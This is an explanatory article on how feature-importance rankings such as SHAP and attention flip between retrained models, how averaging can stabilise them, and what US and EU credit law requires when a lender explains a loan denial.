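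The flip rate for two features is the share of retrained models that rank them in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. If 14 of 20 retrained models rank salary above bonus and 6 rank bonus above salary, the flip rate is 6/20, or 30%. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses this definition in a survey of 77 datasets. Some of its other experiments instead use the share of model pairs that disagree, which would be 44% in this example.

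### Why boosting favours the feature it chooses first

Suppose salary and bonus have a correlation of 0.9 and predict default equally well. When a boosted model makes its first split, a tiny difference in the sampled rows decides between them. Say it picks salary. The part of bonus that salary can't predict has only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of bonus's variance. Caraker and colleagues assume that the two features then compete for every later split in the proportion 1 to 0.19, so salary gets 84% of the splits and bonus gets 16%. For a correlation of ρ,

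splits on the feature chosen first / splits on the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is 5.3 in this example. With another random seed, the model might have started with bonus, and the shares would be reversed.

At a correlation of 0.9, the measured effect is smaller than the formula predicts. In XGBoost models trained on simulated groups of five features with that correlation, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. At a correlation of 0.3, the deepest trees still had a ratio of 2.2, while the formula gives 1.1. Caraker and colleagues explain the single-split result by noting that one split captures only about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this doesn't explain the results for the deepest trees.

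A random forest trains its trees independently, so an early choice of salary has no influence on later trees. Over many trees, salary and bonus get nearly equal shares of the splits. Caraker and colleagues derived this result informally and did not test it on data. The ranking is still unstable, because tiny differences decide which of the two features ranks higher. But their bars would be almost the same length, so a reader could see that their order means little.

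### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues call a ranking faithful if it puts features in the order of their importance in the model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks every pair without ties. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if equally good models put some pair of features in opposite orders.

The proof starts with two models, one that relies more on salary and one that relies more on bonus. A complete ranking has to put one of these features higher, say salary. If the ranking is also stable, it puts salary higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on bonus.

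This argument holds for any kind of model and any measure of importance, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But the argument comes close to restating its premise, and they concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with one another. The argument's practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree.

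Researchers have argued that if two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank above the other in half of the retrained models. Their argument that exact ties almost never happen is informal. Correlation alone is not enough to produce this even split. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%.

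An approximate formula combines the two influences:

flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the average gap between the two features' importances over many retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is about 16% when Δ equals σ and about 2% when Δ is twice σ. On 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when Δ was at least half of σ. Below that, it overestimated the flip rate, predicting 40% on average when the observed average was 18%.

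It is less clear how different the features' true effects must be to prevent flips. When the correlation is 0.9 and the effects differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's simulations and 0% in another. Switching to another version of SHAP doesn't help when the effects are equal, since both versions that Caraker and colleagues tried had flip rates close to 50%.

### What depends on split counts

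The results about the size of the effect need a stronger assumption, that a feature's importance is proportional to its split count, because the ratio 1/(1 − ρ²) describes split counts. Caraker and colleagues tested this assumption on 50 XGBoost models by dividing each feature's SHAP importance by its split count. If the assumption held, this quotient would be the same for every feature in a model, but its standard deviation was 35% of the mean for single-split trees and 66% for trees six levels deep.

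They therefore describe these results as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their proof that averaging over models gives interchangeable features exactly equal importance also assumes that the proportion is the same from one model to the next. The four-line proof uses neither assumption.

### How common flips are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

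The paper's introduction describes this as a change in the most important feature, but the survey did not measure that. A swap between the 15th and 16th features was enough to classify a dataset as unstable. Large datasets also have more feature pairs, so at least one is more likely to cross the threshold by luck. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it in a sample of 20 models. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% conservative because the test misses many borderline pairs. But a dataset with dozens of nearly stable pairs would probably be classified as unstable too.

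They also acknowledge that the datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection and may not be typical of the data that models in use handle. When they repeated the test on eight datasets with other tree depths and learning rates, between 50% and 75% of them were unstable.

The breast cancer data better shows how much of a ranking changes. Of 435 pairs of features, 162 (37%) had a flip rate above 10% over 50 models. However, each model used a different split of the patients into training and test data, so the importances came from different patients. When every model used the same split, the number fell to 102 (23%).

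The remaining variation came from XGBoost's random sampling of rows during training. When the researchers turned it off, XGBoost became deterministic and all 50 models gave the same ranking. The flips returned when they trained each model on a different 80% of the data. A lender can make its ranking reproducible by fixing its settings, but new data may still change it.

### Other causes of disagreement

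Some explanations change even when the model doesn't. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP (2026)* gives the example of a loan applicant whose main reasons for denial changed when the explanation software ran again on the same model. The software estimated Shapley values from random samples. TreeSHAP avoids this problem for tree ensembles because it computes the values exactly for a given reference.

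Caraker and colleagues compared this sampling noise with the effect of retraining. When they explained one small neural network 20 times with different random reference cases, 11% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. Flips also occur with methods other than SHAP. On XGBoost models for the same breast cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance.

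Changing the type of model can also change feature attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation (2026)* reports 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. Tree-based and linear models gave systematically different attributions even when their predictions were the same.

### Reasons for a loan denial

Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender with 10,000 applications. Five of the features were kinds of pay (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7, and three were unrelated to the others. The researchers trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the reasons for denying the same people across models. The top reason varied between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, and the top two reasons varied for 71.8%. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

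The 43.2% appears to include applicants whose top reason differed in only one of the 25 models. If so, a single retraining would change the top reason for fewer applicants.

The result also depends heavily on the design of the simulation. In another simulation, with income and debt-to-income ratio as the correlated features, 20% of reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. In yet another, the same two features had a correlation of 0.99 but a flip rate of only 8%, although the paper's introduction had described the choice between them as a coin flip.

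Real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lending company, showed no unstable pairs, although three pairs of features had a correlation above 0.5. An applicant's age and length of credit history, for example, had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much to the model's scores. In a smaller German dataset, however, the applicant's type of job and telephone ownership had a flip rate of 40%, though this estimate came from only five models.

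### One hundred credit card models

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with different seeds on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models predicted default about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by total absolute SHAP value.

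| Feature | Rank in the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
| Amount of September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |

Features at the top and bottom of the ranking hardly moved, while some in the middle moved a lot. Overall agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.9775, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure overstates how stable the rankings were, because it includes columns that are almost empty. For example, the column for payments eight months late in April ranked last in all 100 models, but only two of the 30,000 accounts had such a payment.

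These are global rankings, so they don't show whether individual applicants would get the same reasons. Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender uses an important but unstable feature in its explanations to customers. This is a sensible check on the model, but if the model that made the decision relied on that feature, leaving it out would make the explanation less faithful.

### Four kinds of fraud model

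In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin (2026) compared four kinds of model on 590,540 card transactions, training each with three seeds. The graph model was a neural network that links each transaction to earlier ones that share details such as the card used. Uddin measured agreement over the 30 most important features. The table also gives the share of the fraud score that disappeared when Uddin replaced the top ten features with values from other transactions, which is a form of comprehensiveness. The other measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher means better fraud detection.

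| Model | Agreement after retraining (W) | Share of fraud score removed | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.951 | 38% | 0.353 |
| XGBoost | 0.907 | 56% | 0.503 |
| Transformer | 0.858 | 40% | 0.385 |
| Graph model | 0.826 | 36% | 0.376 |

The LSTM had the most stable explanations, but it was the worst at detecting fraud, and its top ten features accounted for a smaller share of its score than XGBoost's top ten did.

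With only three rankings, W overstates agreement, because it averages one-third even if the orders are random. A W of 0.826 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.74 between pairs of retrained graph models, and 0.951 to about 0.93 between pairs of LSTMs. Because the random average depends on the number of rankings, these figures are not directly comparable with Lin and Wang's, which came from 100 models.

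Three seeds are too few to order the four models with confidence. Uddin also used different explanation methods, TreeSHAP for XGBoost and a method based on averaged gradients for the others. The LSTM's attributions covered only the current transaction, with the card's history held fixed. An earlier version of the study, which used a different explanation method and definition of stability, found the LSTM's attributions unstable, but Uddin has withdrawn that conclusion.

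### Attention rankings after retraining

Caraker and colleagues looked for similar changes in attention. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by training the already trained model further on film-review sentences, using five different seeds. They then ranked the tokens of ten test sentences by the attention each received, averaged over all heads and layers. The flip rate was above 10% for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens, including "not" and "bad". This share was the same when they trained for three times as long.

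With only five models, one model that differs from the others is enough to exceed 10%. The full rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.956. All five runs also started from the same pre-trained model, which probably kept them similar. Imitating retraining by adding random noise to the model's parameters made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise changed the parameters far more than fine-tuning does.

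The attention results are presented as preliminary, not as an extension of the theorem. They fit with Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier seed test, in which attention varied little between seeds on film-review sentences but a lot on some hospital records.

### Averaging over many models

To stabilise rankings, Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH. The developer trains many models, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. If the models are independent, averaging over M of them divides the variance by M. To keep a pair's flip rate at or below 5%, the developer needs

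M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

so 11 models are enough if the average gap is half its standard deviation. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

Adding trees to a single model does not stabilize rankings as well as averaging over several models. In their earlier paper on boosting, Caraker and colleagues measured how well rankings agreed between repeated runs on simulated data, with 1 as perfect agreement. The best single model scored 0.958, and one very large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. DASH and plain averaging over models with different seeds both scored about 0.98, so the variety that DASH adds to the models' settings made little difference there.

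Averaging works slowly when two features are almost equally important. For the two measurements of tumour size, the flip rate changed as follows:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The formula gives about 120 models for this pair. The zero at 50 is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models in total and every average of all 50 is the same. The simulated lender may have the same problem. Averaging made the top reason completely stable, but if the average included all 25 models, there was no other average to compare it with.

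If two features have exactly the same importance, training more models will not determine their order. The difference between their averages shrinks, but which average is larger still depends on chance. The analyst has to declare a tie, and Caraker and colleagues suggest doing so when the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

A more serious limitation is that the average describes the group of models, while only one of them made the decision. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points to an applicant's risk score for a low salary and ignores bonuses, and an equally good retrained model does the reverse:

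| Model | Points for low salary | Points for low bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Model that made the decision | 2 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The average attributes half of this applicant's lower score to the low bonus, but a higher bonus would not have changed the score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a US lender's stated reasons must relate to factors it actually considered or scored. Averaging can therefore produce a wrong reason even when that reason is stable.

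Caraker and colleagues nevertheless recommend DASH for denial notices. In their example, the lender would name income and debt-to-income ratio as joint main reasons, which they call honest and compliant. But they also say that DASH explains what a class of models tends to learn and doesn't change the model in use. For questions about a specific model, such as debugging, they advise reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. That advice suits a denial notice better, since the notice also concerns a specific model. The lender can still use the retrained models to see which of its reasons depend on chance in training.

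A lender could remove the mismatch by making its decisions with the average of the models' scores. Shapley values add up across models, so if every model uses the same reference, the average of their attributions for an applicant equals the attribution for the averaged score. In the example, a low salary and a low bonus would then each add 1 point to the score the lender uses. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling (2023)* found that explanations of such combined models agreed with one another more than explanations of single models did. The lender would have to run every model for every application and average the attributions with their signs, because the absolute values that DASH averages don't add up in this way.

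## What the law requires lenders to explain

US lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before they used machine learning to decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later Congress added race, age and other grounds, along with a duty to tell rejected applicants why they were denied. The Senate committee behind the change expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where their credit fell short, and an unfaithful explanation defeats both purposes.

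### Specific principal reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the act, sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it denies the application, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The same applies to some other unfavourable decisions, such as cutting an existing customer's credit limit.

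The reasons a lender gives must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or scored too low. A lender therefore can't just report that its model put the risk of default above the threshold.

According to the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant may not see what a factor, such as "age of automobile", has to do with creditworthiness. ECOA protects lenders from liability if they comply with the commentary in good faith.

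The commentary requires little else. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to use any particular method to choose them.

The lender still has to know whether each feature raised or lowered the applicant's predicted risk, even if it doesn't report this. Suppose long residence lowered the risk more than any other feature changed it. Residence would then have the largest attribution by absolute size, but it can't be a reason for the denial. Gain and raw attention weights have no sign, so the lender couldn't use either to rule residence out.

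### Decisions made in several steps

Many lenders combine a model with other checks, and the commentary has rules for these cases. If the model rejects the application, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passes the model but an employee rejects it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score falls between the approval and denial ranges and an employee then denies the loan, the reasons must come from both steps. A lender that automatically denies applications because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact.

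A lender can explain its model accurately and still give the wrong reason for a denial. For example, an applicant's high debt might raise the predicted risk, but not enough for a denial. An employee then turns the loan down because of an earlier default with the same bank. TreeSHAP might correctly rank debt as the largest influence on the score, but the lender must give the earlier default as the reason.

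If an application lacks some information but contains enough for a decision, a lender that denies it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

The sample forms in Regulation B can also tempt lenders to rely on a checklist of common reasons. Appendix C, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns that ticking a box doesn't satisfy the duty if the reasons on the form are not the factors the lender actually used. For example, a lender that considers references from banks but disregards those from finance companies should cite "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would lead the applicant to seek references the lender disregards.

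### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies when a lender uses outside information. If a credit score played a part in the denial, the lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The statute defines key factors as those that hurt this particular person's score, listed in order of their effect on it. The lender therefore has to put the factors in the right order as well as choose the right ones. ECOA has no explicit requirement about order.

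Under the CFPB commentary, this list doesn't replace the reasons required by ECOA. The key factors explain the credit score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. For example, an applicant's score might be low mainly because of heavy card use, while the lender's own model, which uses the score as one of many inputs, leads to a denial mainly because of low income. The applicant needs both lists, and copying the key factors into the ECOA list would give the wrong reason for the denial.

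PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender rejects an applicant after reviewing rental history, the applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a consumer report contributed to the denial, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, but there is no such company to name if the applicant supplied the record. ECOA requires the lender to give specific reasons in both cases.

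### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In the first, it said lenders may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions", as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This came close to requiring lenders to test faithfulness, though the CFPB did not name a test.

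The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), warned lenders against choosing the closest item on the sample forms' checklist when a model had used less familiar data. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice that also covered many other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it didn't think anyone's reliance on the guidance was a sufficient reason to keep it. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the CFPB planned to keep reviewing the documents.

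The CFPB made no specific objection to the two circulars on credit denials when it withdrew them. It did complain that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, and it criticised one opinion, on fees for account information, in some detail. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes legal treatises on consumer law, counts 67 withdrawn documents in its summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). NCLC goes slightly too far in saying that the CFPB's notice doesn't question the content of any of them.

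The legal duty didn't depend on the CFPB's circulars, which are general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, as *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains. A lender that can't identify the factors its model scored still can't comply with Regulation B. But the explicit warning that approximate explanations need validating is gone, so lenders are under less pressure to validate them. The CFPB also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, though other federal agencies and the states can enforce many of the same laws, and rejected applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

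### The rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that changed Regulation B more substantially. It took effect on July 21. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rule eliminates the effects test, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

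Under the effects test, also called disparate impact, a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, even unintentionally. Investigators looked for such effects in statistics on who got loans. The CFPB will no longer apply this test under ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the agency over the rule (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

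The new rule left the notice duty in place, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. The Federal Reserve's own version of Regulation B, which covers certain car dealers, contains the same duty. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026 (eCFR, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*).

Even accurate notices are a poor substitute for the effects test. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. Suppose a model penalises gaps in rental history, and these gaps are much more common in one ethnic group. "Rental history" would then be a faithful reason for each denial, but no applicant could tell from it that the model was rejecting the group at a higher rate, because seeing that requires comparing many decisions.

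### Bank supervision and Colorado

Bank supervisors can demand more information about a model than an applicant receives. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They asked banks to have people who didn't build a model test it and challenge its assumptions. More recently, the two agencies have begun asking banks in routine examinations to identify where they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to a Reuters report described in Mortgage Professional America's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*. The OCC is also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, PYMNTS reported in November. These reviews could uncover an unreliable explanation method, but they don't give applicants any further right to an explanation.

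Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, which covered lending, went further than federal law. It would have required a company to explain an unfavourable decision by giving the principal reasons, how much and in what manner the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It would also have let the person correct wrong data and appeal. The requirement to explain the manner in which the system contributed goes beyond ECOA, under which a lender need not describe how a factor counted. Colorado has since amended the act, which is now due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so lenders may not have to follow the 2024 wording.

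### Two European rulings

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether these rules covered credit scores, because the agency that computes a score usually isn't the company that turns the applicant down.

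The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The court reasoned that if scoring didn't count as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation, since the agency would owe them none and the lender wouldn't have the information to give one.

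A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough.

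The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A list of Shapley values may not show this. The applicant with high debt and a missed payment in the three-leaf tree has a logit of 1, with Shapley values of 1 for debt and 2 for the missed payment. If the lender denies every application with a logit above −1, a clean payment record alone would lower the logit only to 0, still too high for approval. Low debt alone would not change the logit. Both would have to change for the applicant to be approved, which the two Shapley values don't show.

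If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender must provide these explanations even if another company built the model. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

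An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. These duties include requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so its starting date is less clear.

Member states had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive sooner, from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also put their case to a human and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, these rights also apply when a decision is only partly automated, so a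 lender can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on the model's result.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

None of these laws requires lenders to use attention weights, gain or SHAP. A lender can use any of them, or another method, but it remains responsible for the accuracy of the reasons it gives. The laws also set no numerical standard, such as a minimum comprehensiveness score, and Regulation B doesn't specify how large a factor's effect must be for the factor to count as a principal reason.

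The US wording nevertheless rules out some explanations. Since the reasons must relate only to factors actually scored, a lender should not name a feature that the model ignores. Shapley values can lead to this error if the calculation fills in absent features with values from similar applicants, but not if it uses reference values. The ban on leaving out a principal reason also means a lender can't drop a feature from the notice just because its rank changes when the model is retrained.

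The "age of automobile" example puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender must give the actual reason even if it seems odd, and may not replace it with one the applicant would find more sensible. The Court of Justice also required the explanation to be understandable when it rejected a formula alone as sufficient. A formula describes the model perfectly, but an applicant who can't understand it can't check or contest the decision.

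## How reasons for a credit denial are computed

To find the reasons for a score, a lender has to compare the applicant with a baseline, for example to explain why the score is 140 rather than 170. The reasons depend on which baseline the lender chooses and how the lender divides the difference in scores among factors that act together.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each characteristic of an application and adds them up. A typical scorecard from FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, has up to 20 characteristics in five groups. Many scorecards are logistic regressions. As Sudjianto and Burakov explain, the developer divides each characteristic into categories and computes a weight of evidence for each category. This measures how common the category is among defaulters relative to other customers. If a category contains 20% of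 defaulters and 5% of other customers, its weight of evidence is ln(20/5) = 1.39. Multiplying this by a regression coefficient gives the category's contribution to the score.

Because the score is the sum of the points for each characteristic, the lender can subtract the applicant's points on each characteristic from a standard and rank the shortfalls. The invented applicant below scores 140, and the pass mark is 170. Shortfalls are in brackets.

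| Characteristic | Applicant | Maximum | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 55 | 75 (20) | 50 (−5) | 65 (10) |
| Card use | 30 | 65 (35) | 48 (18) | 50 (20) |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 75 (55) | 33 (13) | 50 (30) |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 50 (15) | 41 (6) | 42 (7) |
| Total | 140 | 265 (125) | 172 (32) | 207 (67) |

The CFPB commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods, which correspond to the last two columns. The lender can compare the applicant with people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either example's. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes the comparison with the maximum, known as points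 below maximum, as an industry standard.

The main reason for this applicant's denial is a short credit history under two of the comparisons and card use under the third. The applicant scored 20 points below the maximum on missed payments, but missed payments aren't a reason in the comparison with people who barely passed, because the applicant did slightly better than they did on that factor. The commentary's example methods can disagree, so a rule that accepts results similar to either one gives lenders a lot of freedom in choosing which reasons to report.

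Comparing applicants with the maximum also produces reasons for people who are unlikely to be denied. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, people with scores in the high 700s or 800s still get negative reason codes, generally because they are just short of the maximum on some characteristic. A denial notice has to explain why the applicant was not approved, rather than why the score isn't perfect.

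### Gain, attention and stand-in models

A gain ranking or an attention map alone cannot produce this list of shortfalls. Gain is the same for every applicant. Neither measure shows whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant, or provides a standard for comparison, such as the points that approved applicants received.

Another option is to fit a simple model alongside the complex one and take the reasons from the simple model. McBurnett and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, tested this with a neural network that predicts serious late payment from 30 characteristics, using a logistic regression on the same characteristics as the simple model. Among people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The main reasons, or their order, differed for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection,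 while the regression's was card use, which wasn't among the network's top four.

The regression would mislead people less often than the 95% figure suggests, since that figure includes cases where only the order changed. Equifax also has an interest in the result, because the network is its product. But the test still illustrates the risk of using one model to make a decision and another to explain it.

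### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method that takes the reasons from the model that made the decision. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has five steps:

1. Group related features, such as different measures of late payment, into factors that can serve as reasons.
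2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Subtract the reference's log-odds of default from the applicant's.
4. Divide this gap among the factors using Shapley values.
5. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Shapley values computed with a single reference profile, as here, are called Baseline Shapley values. If the model just adds up separate effects, each share is the difference between the applicant's and the reference's points, as on a scorecard. Averaging over orders matters only when features interact. Suppose the log-odds are b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, the denied applicant has the values d₁ and d₂, and the approved reference has a₁ and a₂. The first feature's share is then

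E₁ = (d₁ − a₁) × [b₁ + b₁₂ × (d₂ + a₂) / 2]

so the formula evaluates the interaction at the midpoint of the other feature's two values. With five factors, the lender has to run the model on only 32 combinations of values.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network constrained so that the predicted risk can't fall when, for example, the number of overdue accounts rises. They argue that without such constraints a model's decisions can't have reasonable explanations. The simulated lender denies anyone whose probability of default is above 25%. The reference profile has the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a default probability of 1.6%. The table shows how much each factor added to the log-odds of default for two denied applicants.

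| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Credit use | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Credit history was the most important feature in the model overall, but late payments were the main reason for the second denial. Inquiries contributed nothing to that denial because neither the applicant nor the reference had any.

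Grouping keeps the notice from giving the same reason more than once. When Nair and colleagues treated the ten features separately, three of the second applicant's four largest contributions came from different measures of late payment. Grouping also avoids running the model on contradictory profiles, such as someone with four overdue accounts but no amount overdue. A lender has to group the features before the calculation, rather than run TreeSHAP on individual features and add up the results. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its features' values.

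### Choosing the approved profile

The applicant with a 29.4% risk only just missed approval. Their log-odds were −0.88, which is 0.22 above the 25% cutoff's log-odds of −1.10. But the method explained the applicant's difference from the reference, whose log-odds were −4.12, a gap of 3.24. About 93% of that gap lies on the approved side of the cutoff, so most of the explanation is about why the applicant wasn't an excellent risk rather than why they were denied.

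Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They note that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. They also consider using the profile on the approval boundary that is closest to the applicant's, which would show the smallest change needed for approval. However, the model's boundary is only an estimate, and the reference would differ from one applicant to the next, which could be hard to explain to customers.

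Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approved it, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. One of the commentary's examples also uses people who barely passed as the reference. This is a good argument, but it doesn't make other references unlawful, since the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

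Even when denied applicants are compared only with people who barely passed, the choice of those people can change the main reason for denial. Sudjianto (who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure) and Burakov applied the same kind of Shapley calculation to XGBoost models trained on simulated credit records. They compared each denied applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. People counted as similar if they ended up in the same leaves of the model's trees. Switching from random to similar people changed the main reason for 32% of denied applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

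They describe one applicant who was using 53% of the available card credit and had an account at least 90 days overdue:

| | Random people who narrowly passed | Similar people who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Their average card use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | 0.40 | 0.00 |
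| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

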